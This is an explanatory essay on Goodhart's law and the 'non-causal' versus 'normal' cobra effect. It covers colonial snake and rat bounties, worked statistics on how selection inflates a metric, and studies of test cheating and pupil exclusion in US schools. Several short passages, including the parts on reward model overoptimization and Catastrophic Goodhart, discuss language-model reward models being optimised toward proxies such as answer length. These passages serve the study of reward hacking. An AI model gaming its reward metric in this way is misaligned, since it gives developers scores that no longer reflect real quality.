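# The non-causal cobra effect and gaming that leaves the goal untouched

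## What the two cobra effects are

The non-causal cobra effect is a failure of incentives in which an authority rewards someone for a measured quantity, and that person ruins it as a measure simply by choosing among the available cases. The person picks cases that score high, without changing the cases or forging their scores, and those cases turn out worse than their scores suggest. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant introduced the term in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), alongside a "normal" cobra effect, in which the rewarded person raises the number by changing something in the world or the measurement itself.

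Manheim and Garrabrant classify cheating that affects only the reported number under the normal cobra effect, though the name "non-causal" can easily suggest otherwise. For example, a hospital might misreport its waiting times while patients wait exactly as long as before.

### Goals, metrics and two ways to act on them

The regulator, such as a government, an employer or the developer of an AI system, has a goal, G, that it cannot observe directly, so it sets a metric, M, as an observable stand-in. The agent is whoever is rewarded according to M. Formally, G and M each assign a number to every possible state of the system. In the simplest version of the model, the regulator picks a threshold c and permits only the states in which M is at least c.

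Setting such a threshold is a form of selection, which narrows down the cases without changing any of them. Intervention means setting a variable in the system so that its usual causes no longer determine it. Suppose a basketball club wants able players (G) and judges applicants by height (M). Signing the tallest applicants is selection and doesn't change anyone's height. If someone at the club writes "seven feet" on a six-foot player's form, they are intervening on the metric.

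Either kind of act can break the link between M and G. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control, and people now call this Goodhart's law. Garrabrant argued in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a post on the web forum LessWrong, that the law covers at least four mechanisms. In a short summary near the top of the post, he illustrates all four with basketball:

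- Regressional Goodhart: the metric is the goal plus some noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for high noise, and the goal falls short of what the metric suggests. Height helps, but a random seven-footer in their twenties is probably worse than the best player, who is only 6'3".
- Extremal Goodhart: selection reaches extreme cases in which the usual relation between metric and goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", needed leg braces to walk.
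- Causal Goodhart: someone intervenes on a metric that merely correlates with the goal, and the goal does not follow. A person who wants to be taller notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball.
- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent with different aims exploits the regulator's reliance on the metric. Aspiring professionals lie about their height.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Regressional error occurs at every level of the metric, and a regulator who knows how noisy M is can discount for it. Extremal error appears abruptly and is harder to predict. Manheim and Garrabrant trace it to two sources. The regulator may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line to a curve that bends only outside the observed range, or the system itself may behave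 differently outside that range, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

Manheim and Garrabrant also divide causal Goodhart into three types, according to where someone intervenes. The first is acting on a shared cause of the metric and the goal, and it is the only type that must involve the goal. Their example is a teacher who drills general test-taking skills, which weakens the correlation between two tests that used to predict each other. The second is acting on an intermediate variable in the causal chain from goal to metric, which can raise the metric without necessarily affecting the goal. The third, which they call metric manipulation, is setting the metric directly and leaving everything else alone, so by definition it does not affect the goal.

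The adversarial variant uses the same mechanisms as the other three, but an agent rather than the regulator selects or intervenes. The 2018 paper distinguishes two cases that the 2017 post did not separate. In adversarial misalignment, the agent has its own goals and exploits the regulator's use of the metric without any reward from the regulator. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the agent's motive by attaching an incentive to the metric.

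### The cobra bounty

In the usual telling, the British administration in colonial Delhi offered money for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. When the administration found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their snakes, which left more cobras than before. The German economist Horst Siebert coined the term "cobra effect" in 2001, in his book *Der Kobra-Effekt*. Manheim and Garrabrant cite Siebert but call the episode "supposed".

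They were right to hedge. *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, by the Friends of Snakes Society, is the fullest check of the story. The society, an Indian snake rescue and conservation group, wants people to drop the term, so it isn't neutral, but it works from newspapers and archive files that it cites by date and number.

In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, began paying two annas for every venomous snake killed. (Two annas, an eighth of a rupee, was about a day's wage in Bengal.) Claims rose from 74 snakes in March 1872 to 425,057 in March 1873, and over the full year the government paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million snakes. In May 1873 it restricted the reward to cobras and halved it. That September a British newspaper, the *Morning Advertiser*, reported the cut and repeated an allegation that some people had been breeding cobras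 for the money. The writer doubted this because the province had so much uncultivated scrub that the supply of wild snakes seemed unlimited.

Officials took up the idea anyway. In 1877 the government of Bombay declined to raise its rewards because doing so would "put a premium on breeding", though its resolution mentions no case of snake breeding. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society whether the rumours were true. *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward* (1887), a note in the society's journal, prints the reply of the society's honorary secretary, H. M. Phipson, who thought breeding in confinement "highly improbable". As far as Phipson knew, cobras had never bred in captivity, and the local vipers would have needed a carefully built serpentarium. He guessed that the rumour began because people who found snake eggs kept them until they hatched and claimed the reward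 if the young were venomous, a habit he considered harmless.

The Friends of Snakes Society overstates this reply slightly by calling it unequivocal. Phipson was giving an informed opinion about two districts, and the journal added that the sooner someone found out the truth, the better. The society also relies on Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical official at the India Office, who wrote in 1891 that breeding would never pay because venomous snakes take so long to grow. The society finds Fayrer especially credible because he supported bounties, but that seems a reason to trust him less. Breeding was a standing objection to the rewards he wanted, so he had a motive to dismiss it.

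His arithmetic looks sound, though. Felix Eickelbeck, a historian of the colonial campaign against wild animals, reports in *Wilde Hunde und anderes „Ungeziefer“* (2015) that 213,689 rupees were spent on snakes and 3,684,935 snakes were killed from 1879 to 1888. That is a little under one anna per snake, or less than half a day's wage at the Bengal rate. To earn it, a breeder would have had to feed the snake for a long time and avoid being bitten.

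None of this stopped the rumour. In Hansard (1907), the record of the British Parliament, a member named Rees stated as fact to the Secretary of State for India, John Morley, that rewards encouraged snake charmers to breed venomous snakes. Morley answered that the sums were too small to bother about and did not address the breeding claim.

The evidence consists of rumours of cobra breeding from 1873 onwards and experts' doubts about them. The Friends of Snakes Society found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution, though that does not prove that nobody bred cobras for money. Most of this evidence also comes from Madras and Bombay, while the popular version is set in Delhi. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) reports little historical evidence for the Delhi story either.

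Colonial records do document another kind of gaming. According to Eickelbeck, officials circulated a memorandum in 1874 to help colleagues tell species apart, especially the young, because people kept passing off the cubs of other wolf-like animals as wolf cubs. Each false cub added one to the count without reducing the number of wolves.

### One incentive, two ways of responding

Whether or not it happened, the breeding story works as a model. Manheim and Garrabrant start both cobra effects from the same event, in which the regulator changes what the agent wants. They even write the same equation under both definitions:

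agent's new goal = agent's old goal + regulator's metric

The regulator's own goal, G, does not appear on the right-hand side. The reward gives the agent a reason to raise M, but no reason to raise G unless the agent already cared about it. The agent's old goal also stays in the sum, so an agent who dislikes effort or risk will look for the easiest or safest way to get a high M.

In the normal cobra effect, the agent responds by changing the causal structure that the regulator had observed. In the simple model, the agent finds and changes Y, a cause of the metric that the regulator had not noticed or that had always been constant. In the cobra story, the goal G is a city with fewer snakes, the metric M is the number of dead cobras that people hand in, and Y is the number of cobras on farms. Y was zero before the reward, so M tracked the killing of wild snakes quite well. Once people start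 farming cobras, M can rise while the wild population stays the same.

In the non-causal cobra effect, the agent applies only selection pressure. Extremal Goodhart effects then occur, or the regressional ones that were always present get worse. The definition does not require the agent to be dishonest.

Suppose the basketball club pays its scout by the inch, and the scout passes over a gifted 6'3" guard to sign a clumsy seven-footer. The scout has not changed any player or measurement, but the club's signings now include a lot of height that doesn't improve its basketball. This is a non-causal cobra effect of the regressional kind. If the scout searches the whole world and signs someone like Wadlow, the effect is extremal. If the scout instead adds three inches to every player's recorded height, it is a normal cobra effect. The contract and the equation are the same in all three cases and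 only the scout's behavior differs, so a regulator cannot tell from the incentive scheme alone which effect to expect.

### What "non-causal" means

*Goodhart Taxonomy* includes a test that shows what "causal" means. Garrabrant wrote that causal Goodhart goes away if one samples a world in which the metric is already high instead of forcing the metric up. In his example, someone wants an algorithm that performs well on random inputs and chooses one by its performance on some test inputs. Choosing an algorithm does not change how it performs, so causal Goodhart cannot arise. The chosen algorithm may still have been lucky on those test inputs, which is regressional Goodhart.

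"Non-causal" therefore means only that the agent does not intervene. The agent's conduct can still affect the goal. For example, a scout who fills a team with very tall but clumsy players may well harm the goal.

The 2018 paper also uses "non-causal" in this sense under the heading "Non-Causal Goodhart Effects in Causal Systems". There, Manheim and Garrabrant discuss regulators who have the causal diagram wrong but who only select. For instance, a regulator may think that the metric directly reflects the goal when both depend on some third thing. They write that this mistake can produce extremal effects or worsen regressional ones, but cannot produce causal Goodhart. Their definition of the non-causal cobra effect names the same two outcomes, but in that case a rewarded agent does the selecting.

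A teacher who changes students' grades to earn a bonus produces a normal cobra effect, even though learning stays the same and only the number moves. Manheim and Garrabrant use a teacher changing grades to illustrate metric manipulation, one of their three kinds of causal Goodhart. The teacher sets the metric M by hand, so what the student knows no longer determines it. In that passage the teacher is the regulator, and a footnote adds that a teacher who is an agent is a different case, which they take up later. The later discussion doesn't mention the teacher, but its definition of the normal cobra effect lists metric manipulation among the ways an agent can cause it.

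The test gives the same answer when applied to the right person. A ministry that gives prizes to the schools with the best grades is only sampling, and forged grades will still fool it. The 2017 post would count this as adversarial Goodhart, like the players who lie about their height. The 2018 paper also considers what the agent did. The teacher broke the connection between grades and learning by altering the grades, whereas merely entering the students with the best existing grades for the prize would have left it intact.

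A cobra effect is normal rather than non-causal if people change a cause of the metric, even if the goal gets no worse. In the cobra story, breeders hand in farmed cobras while the bounty lasts, and the number of wild cobras need not change. The goal suffers only when the breeders release their cobras. But the breeding is a normal cobra effect from the first day, because it already changes a cause of the metric.

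*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) departs from this usage by treating causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart that can occur under selection. Its example is a model that scores written answers. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so the model may learn to favour length, and selecting the top-scoring answers then yields longer ones that are no better. By Garrabrant's test this is not causal Goodhart, because nobody has intervened. In the 2018 paper's terms it is a case of an ignored shared cause, and so a non-causal effect. Anyone who applies the 2022 sense of "causal" to the 2018 definitions will confuse the cobra effects.

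In 2019, a reader in the LessWrong discussion of the paper asked for a concrete example of the non-causal cobra effect because they had trouble visualising one. The thread contains no reply. The same reader had suggested an example of adversarial misalignment, in which a grant-maker who wants practical applications favours proposals that promise them, so researchers write about applications but go on doing pure theory. This example fits the normal cobra effect better, because the grant money is a reward tied to the metric and the promises are metric manipulation.

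Suppose every researcher in a department writes an honest proposal, and the head, whose budget depends on grants, submits only the five of forty that promise the most. Some proposals promise a lot because the work is close to application, and others because the researchers who wrote them are optimists. Choosing by promises will therefore select many proposals by optimists.

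## How selection alone inflates a metric

The department head's choice fits Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of regressional Goodhart, M = G + noise. Here G is how close a proposal really is to practical use, M is how close the researcher says it is, and the noise is the researcher's optimism or modesty. Suppose that G and the noise are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. An average proposal then scores 0 on both G and M. The funder is the regulator, and the head, whose budget rises with M, is the agent.

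### The best of ten

The head reads ten honest proposals and submits the one with the highest M. Variances of independent quantities add, so M has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. On average, the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is 1.539 standard deviations above the mean, according to the web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The submitted proposal therefore has an expected M of 1.539 × 1.414, or about 2.18.

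Its expected G is about 1.09, half of its M, because G and the noise have the same distribution and, given only their sum, neither is expected to have contributed more. M therefore overstates G by about 1.09 on average.

Nobody lied, and the researchers' claims were right on average across all proposals. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that, in general, someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

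If the head picks the best of 100 proposals instead, the winner lies on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean. The expected M rises to about 3.55 and the expected G to about 1.77. Reading ten times as many proposals adds about 0.7 to G and the same amount to the noise. The funder still gets a better proposal than before, and a much better one than a random draw would give. But a funder who pays by the point of M wastes half the money, because half of the winner's expected M is noise.

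### Choosing noisier options

Now suppose the head can take ten proposals from a more speculative field. True closeness to application varies just as much there, but the noise has a standard deviation of 3. The variance of M is 1 + 9 = 10, and the best of ten has an expected M of about 4.87. When the two variances differ, G's expected share of M is its share of the variance:

expected G = M × variance of G / (variance of G + variance of noise)

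That share is now a tenth, so the expected G is about 0.49. By switching fields, the head has more than doubled the score and more than halved what the funder gets.

This is still selection, because the head has not changed any proposal or made any researcher more optimistic. Manheim and Garrabrant give no numerical example of the non-causal cobra effect. The speculative field seems the clearest case of an agent making a regressional effect worse. Searching 100 proposals instead of ten also widens the gap between M and G, but it leaves the funder better off, whereas the noisier field does not and makes the funder worse off.

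### Crossing a break

Extremal Goodhart can occur without noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's two-regime model, the goal G equals the metric M plus a constant, and the constant changes when M passes a cut-off. Suppose G = M up to M = 2 and G = M − 3 beyond that, perhaps because projects that promise more than 2 are so ambitious that they usually collapse.

An option with M = 1.9 has a G of 1.9, while an option with M = 2.2 has a G of −0.8. An agent paid by M prefers the second, which is 0.3 points higher on the metric but 2.7 points lower on the goal. Above the break at M = 2, an option needs an M of at least 4.9 to match the first option's G. A funder who had seen only cases below 2 would have found a perfect correlation between M and G and had no warning of the break.

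In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant gives a smoother example with two correlated normal variables, a proxy and a goal, allowing only points within a large circle around the origin. As the sample grows, picking the point with the highest proxy value at first yields higher values of both variables. With enough points, though, the chosen point is near the edge of the circle, where the proxy reaches its maximum and the goal is back at zero.

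### A false report with the same score

Suppose instead that the head takes an average proposal, with G = 0, and adds 2.18 to its claims. The funder sees the same score as for the best of ten honest proposals, but G is still 0.

Selection usually changes how well the goal is met somewhat, for better or worse, while falsifying the score does not change it at all. The exception is when the options are equally good, because then the choice between them doesn't affect the goal. Smith and Winkler's example, reproduced in *Optimizer’s curse*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, has three options that are all worth exactly zero, each with an estimation error of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, entirely because of noise.

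### When more selection does harm

In the normal model, more selection always raises the expected G because very large errors are extremely rare, so a very high M usually comes with a high G. With variances of 1, a proposal with G = 3 and noise of 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as one with G = 0 and noise of 6, though both have M = 6. If the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge values are uncommon but not vanishingly rare, a huge M most likely comes from a single huge error, and G can be almost anything.

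El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how selecting on a metric M affects the goal G for several distributions, mostly assuming that the goal and the discrepancy (their word for M − G) are independent. With normal distributions, they found only a "very weak" Goodhart's law, in which the correlation between M and G among the top-scoring cases falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. The result was different when the goal was spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy followed a power law, a common kind of heavy-tailed distribution. As selection tightened, the expected value of the goal rose at first, then dropped sharply back to the average that no selection would give.

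They derive a rule of thumb for such heavy-tailed cases. If M and G have a correlation of 0.9, a regulator should not select more narrowly than the top 49%, and even at 0.99 the limit is the top 14%. With normal errors, their rough formula puts the limit for a correlation of 0.99 at about the top one in 50 billion. The rule doesn't hold for all heavy tails. When the goal also followed a power law, but with a thinner tail than the discrepancy, harm in their example began only around the top one in four million. When the goal had the heavier tail, M remained an excellent guide.

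Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that, under some technical conditions, selecting for an ever higher M brings the expected goal back to its average if the error is independent of the goal and has the heavier tail. They also proved that the same selection raises the expected goal without limit if the error has a sufficiently light tail and the goal has no upper limit. They tested two reward models, programs that score a language model's answers, and found scores consistent with light tails. But they doubt that error and goal are independent in practice.

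Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped that assumption. For normal variables, they found that the expected goal still rises in proportion to the threshold on M, by the factor

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance, which is positive if they tend to rise together. When a and b are equal, the factor is one half whatever c is, so the funder in the first example can go on halving. They call this outcome benign, because the goal keeps improving although its correlation with M among the selected cases fades.

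Their result assumes that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which guarantees that a + c is positive. The speculative field violates this assumption, since a = 1 and b = 9. Suppose that the weakest projects there also come with the most exaggerated promises, so that c = −2. The factor is then −1/6, and the best of ten has an expected M of about 3.77 and an expected G of about −0.63. The funder would do better picking a proposal at random, even though the distributions are normal.

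Heavy tails make dependence more dangerous still. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the goal cannot fall below 0 and the discrepancy tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting hard on M drives the goal down to 0. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already built a case with no such floor, in which the expected goal falls without limit. The discrepancy in that case averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. (The two papers use "strong Goodhart" differently. In 2024 it meant a negative correlation among the top cases, whereas the formal definition of 2025 requires the goal to go to its minimum.)

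Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the developers of general-purpose AI cannot know in advance which case applies, because nobody can write down the true goal and so nobody can know the tail of the discrepancy. That seems right for a regulator who never observes G in any form. A funder who can follow up its highest-scoring projects can learn about the tail, but slowly, because extreme cases are few.

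### Is regressional Goodhart really Goodhart's law?

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a LessWrong post, argues that inflation from selection alone isn't a case of Goodhart's law, because the measure doesn't collapse; it was imperfect from the start and is no worse at the top of the range. The post suggests keeping the name for failures that go beyond this "irreducible error".

The best-of-ten example supports the objection. The expected G is half of M for the winner, just as it is for a mediocre proposal. The correlation between M and G drops from 0.71 among all proposals to about 0.38 among the top tenth, but the post treats this as only a side effect of looking at a narrower range. El-Mhamdi and Hoang base their definition on that drop, so the disagreement is partly over what "a good measure" means.

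With the noisier options, however, a funder who has learned from ordinary proposals to halve M will expect a G of 2.43 from a score of 4.87 and get 0.49. That shortfall goes well beyond the irreducible error, so it counts as Goodhart even under the post's narrower definition. The regularity the funder relied on held for the mix of proposals it used to receive, and the reward gave the head a reason to change that mix, so a defender of the objection can't just reply that M was always a poor guide to the speculative field. The objection therefore applies to plain selection from a fixed pool, but not once a rewarded agent chooses the pool.

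### Shrinking, disclosing and measuring again

The halving is itself a remedy, which statisticians call shrinkage. The regulator pulls each score towards the average, pulling noisier scores further. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods of this kind as "disciplined skepticism". If all options are equally noisy, shrinkage corrects the funder's expectations but doesn't change the ranking, so the top scorer is still the best choice. If the noise differs, shrinkage can also change the ranking. A head paid by the shrunken score would expect 1.09 from the ordinary field and 0.49 from the speculative one, and so would have no reason to switch. However, the funder has to know how noisy each field is.

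Disclosing the number of tries helps a funder check the noise level. The best of ten ordinary proposals would reach 4.87 only about three times in a thousand, so a head who reports ten tries and a score of 4.87 has probably gone to a noisier field, or is lying. Disclosure does not change the estimate itself, since a funder who knows M and the noise level should halve M whether the head read one proposal or a hundred.

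The number of tries matters more if the agent measures one option repeatedly and reports the highest reading. With noise of standard deviation 1, the highest of ten readings is too high by 1.54 on average. A regulator who knows there were ten can subtract that. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found in *Strategic Sample Selection* that when the noise is normal, selected results can inform a decision-maker better than the same amount of random data. But people may not make the correction. In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a laboratory experiment based on an earlier version of this theory, the evaluators departed significantly from the predicted behaviour, and the researchers who could select always gained.

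A regulator who cannot read M at all has to judge a proposal entirely by how many options the agent chose from. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) gives an example in which each option is worth x to the agent and 2 − x to the regulator, with x averaging 1. The agent's favourite of three options has an expected x of 1.83, so the regulator should accept it. The favourite of four has an expected x of 2.08, so the regulator should refuse it. Both sides can gain if the agent picks at random instead. With eight options and a one-in-four chance that the regulator can evaluate the proposal, doing so raises the agent's expected payoff from 0.58 to 0.90 and the regulator's from 0.10 to 1.03.

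The third remedy is to measure the chosen option again. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends choosing by one proxy and estimating the result with a second whose error is independent of the first's. Any lucky error in the first measurement does not affect the second, so the second equals G on average. The table compares this remedy with simple halving.

| Case | Reported M | Half of M | Second measurement, on average |
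| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Best of 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Best of 10, noisier field | 4.87 | 2.43 | 0.49 |
| Option just above the break | 2.2 | 1.1 | −0.8 |
| Best of 3 worthless options | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0 |
| False report on an average option | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0 |

Halving works only in the first two rows. The second measurement works in all six, provided it doesn't share the first one's flaw and the agent can't use it to choose or tamper with it. An instrument with the same break, for example, would read 2.2 again in the fourth row.

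One second reading is also not enough to tell an honest score from a forged one. In the ordinary field, a second reading of the best of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.3, which is more than the difference between the expected 1.09 for an honest score and 0 for a forged one. Averaging over 25 such cases reduces the error to about a quarter of a point, while the speculative field would need about 150 cases for the same precision. An average near zero still does not prove fraud, because an honest agent who picked the best of several worthless options would produce the same result.

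## Fraud, misreporting and leaving cases out of the count

French officials in Hanoi feared that rats would bring bubonic plague to the city, and in April 1902 they offered a reward for every rat killed. The historian Michael Vann told Gilbert in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (2018) that city hall did not want thousands of dead rats on its premises, so it asked people to bring in only the tails and paid about a penny for each. Some people cut off the tails without killing the rats, and the fraud came to light without a second measurement because there were live rats without tails.

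Vann found about a hundred forms in the French colonial archives recording the daily kill. As he told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* (2020), the totals began at a few hundred, were often between 7,000 and 14,000, and passed 20,000 on the highest day. After about three months, officials noticed tailless rats just outside the city. People had been cutting off the tails and releasing the rats, which could then breed. Officials also discovered rat farms in suburban villages and a network smuggling rats and other rodents into Hanoi from all over northern Vietnam.

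Here the goal G is a city with fewer rats, and the metric M is the number of tails handed in. Someone in Hanoi who cuts off a wild rat's tail and releases the rat raises M by one, just as killing it would, but removes no rats. This is metric manipulation, and it leaves the goal almost unchanged, although the tailless rat is now worth nothing to the next catcher. Farming is worse, because each tail adds a rat to the city if the farmers release their rats afterwards. Both are normal cobra effects, because cutting off tails sets the metric directly and farming changes one of its causes.

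The forms record every tail as a dead rat, so they cannot show how many rats the campaign killed. If city hall had asked for whole rats, people would have stopped releasing rats after taking their tails, but farmers and smugglers could still have handed in whole rats.

### Spoofing and filtering

A tail from a living rat is false evidence of a death. An agent can also mislead by hiding some of the true evidence, which leaves a skewed sample. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls manufacturing false evidence "spoofing" and hiding true evidence "filtering". He considers opponents who use these tactics to mislead a machine-learning system that builds its picture of the world from public data. In a financial market, for example, a trader can spoof by posting orders and quickly cancelling them, or filter by trading in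 a "dark pool", a private venue that other traders cannot watch.

The boundary between spoofing and filtering is unclear even in Manheim's own examples. In an earlier forum post, *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions*, he classifies making two offsetting trades and reporting only one as spoofing. Both trades happened and the trader deceives by hiding one of them, so this could just as well be filtering.

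Manheim notes that in some systems nobody can generate arbitrary false data, but selective filtering "can have similar effects". Suppose a restaurant has twelve honest reviews, six with five stars and six with three, for an average of 4. If the owner gets four of the three-star reviews taken down, the average rises to 4.5. Adding twelve fake five-star reviews would have had the same effect. Filtering is more limited than forgery because it can never raise the average above the highest honest rating. It also leaves fewer reviews, which a reader who knows the original number can notice.

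Manheim does not connect filtering with the non-causal cobra effect. He mentions cobra effects only after his list of failures, as cases where badly chosen incentives can cause the others. The connection is an inference from the definitions. Forging a record sets the metric, so it is a normal cobra effect if the motive was a reward. Hiding true records looks like selection, because it chooses among existing cases without changing them.

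Filtering can leave the goal as untouched as forgery does. A restaurant that hides bad reviews serves the same food as before. The basketball scout's kind of selection does affect the goal, because the club has to play with the players the scout signs.

### Changed answers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools who had tampered with the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. They had pupils' answers to every question from 1993 to 2000. After exclusions, the data covered more than 40,000 classroom-years (each is one class in one year).

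They combined two signs of cheating. If a teacher alters answers, the class's scores should jump that year and then rise very little, or even fall, the year after, because the pupils have not really learned more. The answers should also show odd patterns, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers to hard questions. In one suspected class, pupils gained an average of 1.7 years' progress and then went backwards, while pupils in a typical class gained about one year's progress each year.

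In most classes, strange answers and sudden jumps in scores were largely unrelated. But among the classes with the strangest answers, jumps were much more common than the pattern elsewhere predicted. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that cheating occurred on at least one of four tests in 3.4% to 5.6% of classrooms a year, depending on the cut-offs.

The estimate assumes that the two signs would have stayed weakly related if nobody had cheated. The school system let Jacob and Levitt retest some classes under controlled conditions, and the results support this assumption. Scores dropped sharply in the suspected classes, while the others kept their gains.

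The true figure is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered the data by changing three answers for a quarter of a class, their method detected the changes only 4% of the time. They also didn't count teachers filling in answers that pupils had left blank at the end of the test, which seemed quite common.

Their method can't distinguish a teacher who changed answer sheets from one who gave out answers during the test or taught the exact questions beforehand. All three are interventions, so the distinction matters little for the taxonomy. The motive matters because a cobra effect requires a reward. Chicago's new school leadership raised the stakes of the test in 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils. Cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes and did not rise in the others, which suggests that teachers were responding to the incentive.

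### Exempt pupils in Florida

Florida introduced a new state test in the 1996–97 school year and used it to identify low-performing schools. Pupils in most disability categories did not count towards their school's results, so a school could raise its average by moving weak pupils into those categories. To find out whether schools did this, Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, compared each pupil's classification before and after the new test. They followed pupils in six large counties from 1991–92 to 1998–99, with 4.3 million yearly observations.

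The share of pupils in exempt categories rose from 7.3% to 10.8% over the period. In Figlio and Getzler's simplest model, the test was associated with a rise of 5.6 percentage points in a pupil's chance of being in one. That estimate is doubtful because it exceeds the 3.5-point rise in the overall rate, and the model does not account for the fact that classification was already increasing before the test. Among low-income pupils, the rate had risen from 8.7% to 10.6% before testing began.

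Two other results are more convincing. After the test arrived, low-income pupils, who tend to score lower, became more likely than others to enter an exempt category, and this gap remained when Figlio and Getzler allowed each group its own trend over time. The timing also fits, because fourth grade was the first grade in which the test had consequences for schools, and the move from third to fourth grade was the only step in elementary school at which significantly more pupils entered exempt categories than before. That increase came entirely from low-income pupils.

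Figlio and Getzler cite two other studies of Chicago and Texas from the same year that used different methods and also found schools moving weak pupils into special education. They kept their main finding in the published version (Figlio and Getzler, 2006).

Unlike hiding a review, putting a pupil in special education may change what the pupil learns, for better or worse, so it may affect the goal. Figlio and Getzler quote a Virginia school superintendent who complained of a more extreme problem, that the state's exams made it advantageous for schools to drop slow learners altogether. That would deprive those pupils of schooling as well as remove their scores from the average.

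### One pupil fewer

Reclassification by the Florida schools looks like selection because the schools did not change anyone's answers. It also looks like intervention because they changed a fact about each pupil, which was whether the pupil's score counted.

Suppose a school has five pupils who would score 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, for an average of 60. It leaves the weakest pupil out of the test, and the average rises to 65. If the pupils are the cases, the school has chosen four of the five by their scores without changing anyone's score. This is selection, and if the school did it for a reward, it is a non-causal cobra effect.

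Now treat the whole school as one case. A full description of the school includes a variable for each pupil, "is tested", which is 1 if the pupil takes the test and 0 otherwise. The metric is then

M = sum of (score × is tested) / sum of (is tested)

The rules normally set the variable "is tested" to 1 for every pupil, and the school has set it to 0 for one. This is an intervention under the formal definition in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019). It also fits Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model of the normal cobra effect, with "is tested" as the previously constant cause.

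Both descriptions are correct, so the label depends on what one treats as a case. One could choose by asking what the regulator's goal covers. A basketball club wants good players on its team and does not care how well the rejected applicants play, so it makes sense to treat each player as a case. An education ministry wants all five pupils to learn, including the one who missed the test, so it makes more sense to treat the school as the case.

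A drawback of this rule is that most filtering would become a normal cobra effect, because regulators usually care about the cases that an agent hides. Filtering matches the non-causal effect only if one treats the individual records as the cases.

This might not have troubled Manheim and Garrabrant. They discuss a related situation in which an agent exploits the regulator's metric without any reward. They note that the agent could alter the causal structure instead of selecting, but doubt that the difference is critical in that situation.

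### Gaming and improvement

Miller and colleagues make a different distinction, based on what happens to the goal. When people change something about themselves to get a better result from a decision rule, Miller and colleagues call it gaming if the result changes but the quality the rule is supposed to predict does not, and improvement if both get better.

The running example is a software company that favours job applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Applicants who contribute more to please the company are improving if contributing makes people better programmers, but they are gaming if good programmers merely tend to contribute more. The company could see the same correlation between contributions and skill in both cases.

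Formally, the improvement a rule produces is the average true quality after people respond to it, minus the average before. Miller and colleagues say a rule incentivises improvement if this number is positive, and gaming otherwise. A rule that leads to harmless forgery is therefore in the same class as one that makes people worse.

A rule can produce improvement even if it rewards something that has no effect on the goal. In one of their models, which one can read as a story about programmers, practice raises skill and skill raises contributions, but contributions do not raise skill. The company looks only at contributions. What applicants do depends on the cost of adding an amount a of practice and an amount b of contributions. Suppose the cost is

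½ × (1.25a² + 1.25b² − 1.5ab)

The last term makes it easier to increase both together. An applicant who gains one point for each unit of contributions does best by choosing a = 0.75 and b = 1.25, so skill rises by 0.75. If the company's rule stays the same but the last term is +1.5ab, perhaps because practice and contributions take time from the same evenings, the best choice is a = −0.75, and skill falls by 0.75.

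This distinction is independent of the one between selection and intervention. The school with five pupils could reach an average of 65 in at least three ways.

| What the school does | Reported average | True average of all five | Pupils counted | False scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teaches the weakest pupil enough to score 65 | 65 | 65 | 5 | 0 |
| Changes that pupil's score from 40 to 65 | 65 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
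| Leaves that pupil out | 65 | 60 | 4 | 0 |

Teaching is an intervention, but it is improvement rather than gaming. It is not a cobra effect because the metric still tracks the goal.

Ideally a regulator would reward only improvement, but Miller and colleagues proved that designing such a rule requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) reviews later attempts to solve it. Some researchers learn about causes by watching how people respond to a series of rules, and others use published rules as a kind of natural experiment, but these methods only work for predicting quantities, not for sorting people into classes. Finding out whether a score is false or a pupil is missing is usually easier than solving this causal problem.

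### Audits, complete counts and secret metrics

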